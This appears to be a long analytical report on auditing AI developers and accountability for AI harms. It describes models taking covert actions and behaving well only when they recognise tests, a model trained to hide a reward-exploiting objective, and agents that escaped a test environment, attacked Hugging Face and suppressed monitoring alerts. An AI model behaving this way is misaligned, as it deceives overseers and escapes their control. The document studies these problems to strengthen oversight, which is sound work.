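Users also don't choose their requests at random. Someone who wants a model to misbehave will keep trying until something works, and may then post the prompt online for thousands of others to copy. And a model working as an agent has many chances to fail within one task. If each step independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, a 1,000-step task has about a 10% chance of at least one failure.

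### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. OpenAI and Apollo trained OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to avoid covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But OpenAI warned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests may have distorted these results.

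The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the model's chains of thought, and less common when they added such remarks. So part of the improvement may be good behaviour that occurs only in tests.

This can greatly weaken the sampling bound. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. Only 3,000 of the 30,000 tests then provide evidence about its behaviour in use, and the bound rises to about 1 in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, the result provides no evidence about its behaviour in use. The auditor usually doesn't know what share of the tests the model recognises, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

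Records of real use are better evidence than test results, since the model is less likely to respond as if it were being tested. Nobody outside a company has these records for models it uses only internally, which is one of the best reasons for putting auditors inside the company.

### An audit with a known answer

In most audits, nobody can tell whether the auditors missed something. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by giving a model a hidden objective and asking other researchers to find it. This is the same model that recommended chocolate for soup in the work on attribution graphs.

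The objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, to get higher scores. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to act on some of these biases. It also began to act on others that it had seen only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned something more general than the specific behaviors it was trained to perform. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the objective when asked.

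Four teams had three days to investigate the model, knowing only that something might be wrong with it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal information, and searches of the training data. That data included the invented documents, so a team that found one could read about the biases in plain English. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

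The result supports the case for deeper access, but less strongly than it first appears. Even if access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the black-box team. All the successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the experiment can't show which they needed. They also had a reason to suspect a problem, and they could look for it in documents that a real developer would not have planted.

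In a follow-up, researchers who already knew the model's hidden objective found a simple way to expose it. The model had learned to conceal the objective when writing as the assistant, but sometimes revealed it when the researchers had it write the user's side of the conversation. This method doesn't require access to the weights, but most consumer chatbots don't let users try it.

Human teams are expensive, so Anthropic later gave the same kind of task to AI agents. Trenton Bricken and colleagues report in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) that an agent found the hidden objective in 13% of single runs, and 42% of the time when another agent combined the findings of many runs.

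*AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, extends the idea to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country. The investigating agent did best with black-box tools, especially ones that used other models to generate varied prompts. Some interpretability tools that worked well on their own did not help the agent, apparently because it could not use their output well. Models that learned a behaviour from invented documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from examples, so the 2025 experiment probably used one of the easier kinds of case.

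White-box access gives auditors more ways to find problems, but they need skill and time to use them. No one in either study had to ask the developer for permission to look at a particular file.

### The November 2026 pilots

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work inside the company as "embedded assessors". According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has given outside evaluators early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of deception, hacking ability and other risks. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that some evaluators criticise such tests because a check just before release can miss behaviour that appears during training or inside the company.

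The four pilots differ a good deal:

| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the developer's control over them | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a longer assessment planned for 2027 |
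| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's pilot comes closest to the definition of an audit, because it starts from claims that evidence could refute. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team will investigate whether training rewards models for trying to escape control, whether tests can provoke such attempts, whether they occur in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind them. According to Infobae, the team can examine code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but only for the models, periods and questions that OpenAI has agreed to.

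Goodfire's work is further from an audit. It will help OpenAI find and fix problems in training, and its main readers are the people whose work it examines, though it will also publish findings. In his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that this looks like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The help may well make the models safer, but the public shouldn't treat it as an independent assessment.

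The most detailed account of the conditions is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is taking no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. Each team member needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. The team gets a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with their raw chains of thought, selected tests and many transcripts from earlier runs. The team can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

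OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell readers if the cuts affected its conclusions. It is not allowed to publish anything about its results on internal-only models. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also hears disputes that the company's executives have not resolved.

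Apollo's terms with OpenAI limit its contact with staff more than they limit its final verdict. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the conclusion is unfavourable.

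### The dispute over employee-like access

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said interviews matter because employees can raise things an assessor has failed to ask about (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*).

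Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed say the company is retreating from the promise. They include Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who led the 2025 paper on monitoring chains of thought. In a statement quoted by thezvi, Balesni said he had watched auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why that was necessary after Altman's public commitment. All three have a grievance against OpenAI, but they also know from experience how it deals with outside evaluators. Korbak had been its technical contact for two of those evaluators.

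Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that a company under investigation should not set different terms for each investigator. It also cites METR's October proposal that outside experts should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's pilot is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of the systems OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour, still depends on an agreement about its scope.

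In its defence, OpenAI says that nobody has yet worked out how embedded assessments should operate. Its spokesperson told NPR that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that access to code, training data and monitoring systems lets assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". Security is also a reason to limit access, since someone who can read everything at OpenAI can also steal or leak it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* therefore sets out rules for a secure workplace, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

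The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Whether a pilot can still produce a good audit depends on what it claims to show. Apollo mainly needs the training records to judge whether a training run rewarded deception, and it should get many of them. To find out whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, an assessor would need to talk freely to staff and read what they write to each other. According to thezvi, none of the pilots covers that question.

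The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. A company may use its most capable model internally for months before it releases anything comparable, and the public will learn nothing from Transluce about how that model behaves. The board committee will see the results and can act on an alarming finding, but the public has to trust it to do so.

The auditor's right to explain what was missing partly makes up for these limits. If Apollo writes that OpenAI withheld the data for one of Apollo's four questions, readers know to discount that answer. They still can't check the evidence or tell whether OpenAI had a good reason to withhold it.

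Anthropic pledged to host embedded evaluators before OpenAI did, and thezvi describes that pledge as one of employee-level access. Such access would let evaluators follow a question from one team to another without asking the company to approve each conversation, which OpenAI's assessors can't do. But this difference doesn't show that Anthropic's programme is better, because it is between a pledge and a signed agreement, and restrictions usually appear only in the agreement. A fair comparison needs the same facts about both companies, such as how many requests for access each one refused. Transluce has promised to publish its refused requests, which would provide that number for OpenAI.

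### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another non-profit, investigated. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for six days in all.

The investigators had far more material than they could read. Three people who did nothing but read for eight hours a day, at one document a minute, would get through 8,640 documents in six days. The investigators therefore handed much of the analysis to AI agents, and acknowledged in their report that such agents have much worse judgement than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details.

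Auditors can limit this problem by checking a random sample of the agents' work. If they reread 300 randomly chosen summaries and find no serious mistake, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the summaries contain one. This takes only hours, but it won't reveal documents the agents should have flagged unless the auditors also sample from the documents they didn't flag. If the important evidence is in one message among tens of thousands, even a very good sample will probably miss it.

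The investigation was still worth doing because outsiders examined internal records and published an account that OpenAI did not write alone. But it started from a known incident, and an assessor who doesn't know whether anything went wrong has to search as much material without knowing what to look for. Six weeks at OpenAI seems rather short for that.

### Grading audits and protecting researchers

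Readers need a way to tell a brief inspection from a thorough one. One proposal from early 2026 defines four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Judging by their published terms, OpenAI's pilots seem closer to the lower end. A level describes how thoroughly the auditor could investigate, not whether the model passed, so companies may be tempted to advertise a high level as though it were a good result. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which would at least make its report easier to compare with others.

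The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, writes that only a small number of organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that their methods differ. Apollo and METR have both worked with OpenAI, which gives them useful experience but also a reason to stay on good terms with it. Refusing payment, as Transluce does, removes only part of that pressure, because an evaluator that needs a company's permission to do its work can lose that permission after a harsh report.

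Researchers who need no permission can reduce this dependence, but they run legal risks. A developer's terms of service often forbid the probing that exposes faults, and the company can close a researcher's account or sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to do either to people who test their models in good faith. In the 2023 version of its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, OpenAI promised not to take legal action over good-faith security research and waived the terms of service that would have prevented such research.

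That policy covers security vulnerabilities, such as a way to read another customer's data. A researcher who shows that a model ranks foreign names lower can't count on the same protection, because this kind of bias isn't a security vulnerability. The policy also requires findings to stay confidential until OpenAI authorises their release, which it aims to do within 90 days. A delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but much less sense for evidence of unfair treatment that continues in the meantime.

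When someone finds a flaw in a model, the other companies that use the model need to know. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), also by Longpre and colleagues, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws and a central body that passes reports on to every affected developer and deployer. Sharing reports this widely is useful because an attack that works on one foundation model often works on others. The proposal helps only with flaws that outsiders can find, so auditors still need access to the company.

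### Who can require an audit

A company with something to hide can decline a voluntary audit, just as it can decline voluntary disclosure. The law has so far done little about this. California's SB 53 requires large developers to state how far they involved outside evaluators, but it does not require them to involve any. In Illinois, SB 315 is an attempt to put outside audits into state law. Europe's Code of Practice asks signatories with the most powerful models to bring in independent evaluators unless they search and find nobody qualified. Because so few evaluators are available, that exception could matter a great deal.

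The American government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it voluntary, and the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026), describes it as corporate self-policing. The accord has four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord.

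On 3 December, officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to set dates. According to the White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by that date.

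The dates make the accord more concrete, but auditors could start work a month before the companies have agreed on minimum standards, and without standards they have no criteria to apply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single method of testing, and leaves the companies to work out standards together. One company could therefore hire a team to read its training records for a year while another pays for a week of black-box tests, and both could say they had hired an external auditor.

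## Who answers for harm

An audit can expose a serious fault without obliging anyone to act on it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, regulator, parliament, professional body or client. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

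People often confuse accountability with causation, blame or liability. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an imaginary product called NoteAssist. A vendor trains a developer's language model on old visit notes and sells the result to a health system. NoteAssist drafts notes and follow-up plans, which doctors have to check. Months later, the safety office notices delayed follow-up after abnormal scans, often in cases where a doctor had used NoteAssist. Suppose one draft left out a repeat scan, the doctor signed it without reading it, and the patient's tumour spread.

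The missing line and the signature both helped cause the harm, because the patient might have had her scan if either had been different. Whether anyone deserves moral blame depends on what they knew and could have done. Legal liability is a duty to pay or accept a penalty, and the law can impose it on someone who did nothing blameworthy. The vendor can resolve its liability by paying the patient in a confidential settlement, without explaining anything. A doctor who answers all of a safety committee's questions and is cleared has been accountable without being liable.

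### Five positions in one supply chain

Bovens's elements look different for each party behind the patient's note:

| Party | What it can explain | Who can question it | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier (a hospital that provided old notes) | Where the notes came from and what they leave out | The vendor, a data protection authority | Contract claim, fine |
| Developer of the base model | How it trained and tested the model | The vendor, a regulator, a court | Damages, fine, order to change the model |
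| Deployers (the vendor and the health system) | Why they chose the model, how they adapted it, and who approved its use | Each other, a health regulator, a court | Lost contract, damages, restrictions |
| Professional user (the doctor) | Whether she read the draft and why she accepted it | Her employer, a professional body, a court | Discipline, damages |
| Affected person (the patient) | What happened to her | Nobody needs to hold her to account for the harm | She bears the harm already |

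The patient should be able to start the process, but the others hold nearly all the evidence she needs. The doctor is easiest to pursue because her name is on the note, although she knows the least about the model. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The developer knows far more about the model but has no contract with the patient and may not know she exists.

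Even within one company, the forum has to decide who the actor is. Bovens distinguished four options: the organisation, the person at the top, every member equally, or each person according to their own contribution. If the vendor is treated as a single actor, the patient doesn't have to find out which engineer changed a prompt, but that engineer can avoid questions unless the vendor investigates.

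### Nissenbaum's four barriers

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four obstacles to accountability in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her main examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal.

The first obstacle is that many people contribute to a computer system, so it is hard to find one person whose conduct explains a failure. The Therac-25's programmers, safety engineers and managers worked mostly for one manufacturer. With foundation models, the contributors are spread over several companies, and failures can arise from how the companies' work is combined. NoteAssist's vendor might assume the health system will test the tool on scan results, while the health system assumes the vendor has already done so.

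Nissenbaum objected that people treat "bugs" as a natural hazard, which excuses programmers who could have avoided them. Foundation models make this excuse more persuasive, because nobody wrote a rule telling NoteAssist when to recommend a scan. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Nissenbaum and three colleagues warned that developers can present a model's mistakes as an unavoidable part of statistics. But developers can measure how often these mistakes occur and train the model to decline more questions.

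People also blame the computer, which is easier when a program writes "I" and apologises. Calling agents "rogue" can have the same effect. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack involved dangerous actions "that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Even if this is accurate, people chose the models, the test and the environment from which the agents escaped.

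Software companies claim ownership of their products but use licences to disclaim responsibility for faults. Developers of foundation models do much the same in their terms of service, and those who publish weights usually offer them "as is". A vendor that accepts such terms may have to pay for a fault it could neither see nor correct, and the patient never agreed to the terms.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

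Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines create a deeper problem, because there may be harms for which nobody is responsible even after everyone has disclosed everything. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, and nobody wrote that down as rules.
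3. Its manufacturer and operator therefore cannot fully predict or control what it will do.
4. So they are not responsible for harm that results from what it learned.
5. The machine itself cannot take responsibility either.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to stop using such machines, so society would have to accept a gap that the usual ideas of responsibility could not close.

The best reply accepts the third step and rejects the fourth. People can be responsible for choosing to use something they cannot predict, just as the keeper of a tiger is responsible without knowing whom it will bite. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), Deborah Johnson makes the related argument that whether a gap appears depends on how people design these machines and assign duties around them, not on the complexity of the technology.

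The reply is particularly strong for foundation models because most stop learning before anyone uses them. Suppose the health system tests NoteAssist on old cases and finds that two in every 1,000 drafts leave out a necessary follow-up. If doctors use it for 100,000 visits a year, about 200 drafts will have this fault. The health system cannot predict which patients will be affected, but it can judge whether the doctors' checks will catch enough of the errors. It is also responsible if it never ran the test.

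Blame still seems wrong for some harms, such as when no reasonable test would have revealed the failure, or when the tool prevents far more missed scans than it causes. The same is true of a well-tested drug with a rare side effect. People can still arrange compensation in advance and require someone to explain why the risk was acceptable. The reply also doesn't settle how the developer, the vendor and the health system should share responsibility, since each decided to release or use the model.

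### How the law manages without an explanation

Courts dealt with unexplained accidents long before neural networks. In the English case *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by, who could not show what had gone wrong inside. The court held that barrels do not usually fall from warehouses unless someone has been careless, so the warehouse owner had to answer the claim. Strict liability goes further and makes the defendant pay without proof of carelessness.

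These methods work because a court usually has to decide who should bear a loss, which requires less detail than explaining a computation. The patient needs to show that NoteAssist left out the scan and that an earlier scan would have helped her, but not which features were active when it wrote the draft.

The law may entitle a person to reasons for a decision about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian customer was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. A company that relies on a language model for such a decision may be unable to give a faithful explanation.

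### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly applies strict liability to software, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. It treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so a model already on sale by then generally remains under the 1985 rules.

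A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. The injured person can claim against the maker of the product, which would be NoteAssist's vendor, or the maker of a faulty component, which could be the base model's developer. If both are liable, the patient can recover the whole amount from either. Neither can use its terms of service to exclude this liability, which addresses part of Nissenbaum's fourth barrier.

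The patient's claim could proceed as follows:

1. She presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the scan report, the signed note and the safety office's findings.
2. The court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and earlier complaints, while protecting trade secrets.
3. If the vendor does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
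4. If the vendor discloses everything but the technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient can show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The court then presumes whichever of these she has shown to be likely.
5. The vendor can rebut the presumption, for instance with a log showing that the draft did recommend the scan and the doctor deleted it.

The fourth step matters most for opaque models, because "likely" is a lower standard than full proof. Another presumption applies when a product does not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of harm. The doctor's failure to read the draft would not reduce what a liable vendor owes the patient, but the vendor might recover some of it from the health system.

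Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has excluded that defence. This defence would be hard to use for invented facts or missing details, because researchers have described both problems for years.

It is less clear whether bad advice from a chatbot counts as a defect. In *Krone* (2021), the EU court considered a newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and was hurt, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The revised directive likewise says that information is not a product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is also information. The user would reply that the defect is in the software that produced the answer. The user's argument seems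 better, because software, unlike a newspaper column, can be tested and corrected. No court has yet applied the revised directive to this question.

The directive also leaves out many of the people described in earlier sections. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as a job seeker's loss of a week's payment, or discrimination alone. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is also exempt, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

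The health system is not a manufacturer unless it substantially modifies NoteAssist, so a claim against it for careless use would fall under national law. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped with such claims by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A claimant who blames a deployer's carelessness must therefore often prove more than one who blames the product.

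### What the Commission has done with its powers

Regulators can act before anyone proves an injury. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, obtain access to the models for evaluation and require providers to reduce risks. It can also fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million.

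A Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026)). So far it has mostly asked for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents some of the providers. One set of requests covers training data, and Mondaq describes another about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed to the news agency dpa that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests (dpa, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026)).

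The Commission then sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. Virkkunen dates the questions to 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), while Bloomberg's sources say October. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed since, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

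Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December, citing unnamed people, that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The AI Act's exemption for research activities is a legal difficulty because the agents escaped during internal tests. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk, which would get around the exemption, but no court has ruled on that approach.

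In Bovens's terms, the AI Office is a forum that can ask questions and impose consequences, and it is still hearing explanations. It may lack the staff to judge them. In 2026, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The policy group Pour Demain judged its planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Pour Demain also helped write an open letter, which Uuk summarises, urging the EU to build the capacity to verify the computing power and test results that developers report.

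Even an effective regulator does little for someone who has already been harmed. A fine on the developer of NoteAssist's base model would not pay for the patient's treatment. She can report the developer through the AI Office's complaint tool, but she has to go to court to get compensation.

### An airline's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounted fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It replied that passengers could buy a ticket and then apply for the discount within 90 days. The reply linked to a page that contradicted it, and Air Canada refused the refund. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that claim. In *Moffatt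 v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

The decision doesn't say how the chatbot worked, and there is no evidence that it used a foundation model. That hardly matters for accountability, because the tribunal could hold the airline responsible as the deployer without knowing why the chatbot gave its answer. Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer, and the airline could not explain why customers should trust one part of its website more than another. Without the screenshot, it would have been much harder to hold the airline responsible.

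### A false accusation from ChatGPT

OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI* in a court in the US state of Georgia in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving a gun rights group, and it invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled the group's money. The journalist soon realized the accusation was false and did not publish it.

The judge ruled that ChatGPT's false statement about Walters was not enough to make OpenAI liable, partly because OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong and the journalist had not believed the accusation. She also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, or that it was at fault under the stricter standard for statements about public figures. Walters had also conceded that he suffered no actual loss.

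A case with different facts could go the other way. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025, alleging that Google's AI Overview had falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts after reading this. If it can prove that, it will have shown that readers believed the statement and that the company lost money, both of which were missing in *Walters*. The warning and negligence would remain in dispute.

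### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Much of what is known about what happened comes from OpenAI, which announced the attack in July. According to the complaint, OpenAI also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

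Bonta claims that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in an environment with known flaws and misled the public about its safety measures. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also says that nobody knows the true extent of the violations because OpenAI has not been transparent. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major laboratory had identified.

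California has two legal claims. Under its unfair competition law, it has to show that OpenAI acted unlawfully or unfairly, or misled people. For the public nuisance claim, it has to show harm or interference that affects a considerable number of people, which may be difficult because most of the known damage was to a few organisations. The state argues that the risk to everyone else outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

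Neither claim requires an explanation of why the agents attacked. The court can compare what OpenAI told the public with what its staff wrote in internal documents, which a lawsuit can compel the company to produce. If the company produces them, they could reveal more about why the agents attacked than the voluntary audits have.

The state wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the total would be only $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted, for example, each person who received a misleading statement. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and those orders would probably matter more than the penalty.

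Other governments have sued OpenAI on different legal theories. In June, Florida sued for negligence and strict liability, among other claims, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. British Columbia has sued over a school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT (AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026)). The harm in these cases is plain because people died, but the governments have to show that the chatbot contributed to what a person then did. In California's case, the dispute is over the harm to the wider public.

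### Reconstructing an output

All of these claims depend on records. Ojewale and colleagues propose that organisations keep an audit trail, a chronological record that links technical changes to the people who approved them. Ordinary software logs often show that a new version went live but leave out who allowed it and why. To reconstruct the patient's note, an investigator would need:

- the versions of the base model, the vendor's trained version and the prompt template, with the settings that control how the model chooses words
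- the information about the visit that the model received, including any documents or test results the software fetched
- the draft as NoteAssist wrote it, the note as the doctor signed it, and the time of each
- the test results behind the decision to release that version, and the known limits at the time
- the names of those who approved its use, and any conditions or exceptions they set

The last item could be very important. In the imaginary case, the health system first approved NoteAssist for a limited rollout in adult primary care. If a manager later extended it to cancer clinics without a new test, that decision may explain the harm better than anything inside the model.

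The trail has to contain the draft because running the model again may not reproduce it. Language models usually choose words partly at random, and even with the same settings, small differences in rounding can change a word. The vendor may also have retired the model. If a developer changes a model without renaming it, the health system's own log will show only the name. Ojewale and colleagues therefore want developers, vendors and deployers to use shared identifiers, so that an investigator can trace an output across their records.

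The records also have to reveal tampering. One standard method uses a hash function H, which turns any text into a short code that is practically certain to change if the text does. The code for entry i also includes the code for the entry before it:

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If someone alters entry 3, its code changes, and so do the codes of all later entries. The vendor could alter an entry and recalculate the chain, so it should regularly deposit the latest code with an outsider. An auditor can then check that the old records still produce the deposited code. This reveals altered entries but not events the software never recorded. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Logging of an agent's actions should therefore run on a system the agent cannot control.

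Detailed logs put privacy at risk because they would contain patients' medical records. The health system can keep the records itself and deposit only the codes, which reveal nothing useful about the text. It still has to limit who can read the records and decide how long to keep them. Even a complete trail shows only what went into the model and what came out, so the reason the model left out the scan could remain unknown.

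### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Logs help after someone notices a problem, and incident reports can help people notice it sooner. Three delayed scans at one hospital may look like bad luck, but with 60 across 20 hospitals that use the same tool, the pattern would be hard to miss. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a system for reporting such events, partly because even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every harm. It added that existing regulators could use their current powers to deal with many of the problems the system revealed.

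A company can report only the incidents it knows about. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the AI Office, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She said companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. A duty to report therefore requires a duty to monitor. A rise in reports can also mean that a company has improved its monitoring. Regulators also need to know how much people used each model before comparing companies.

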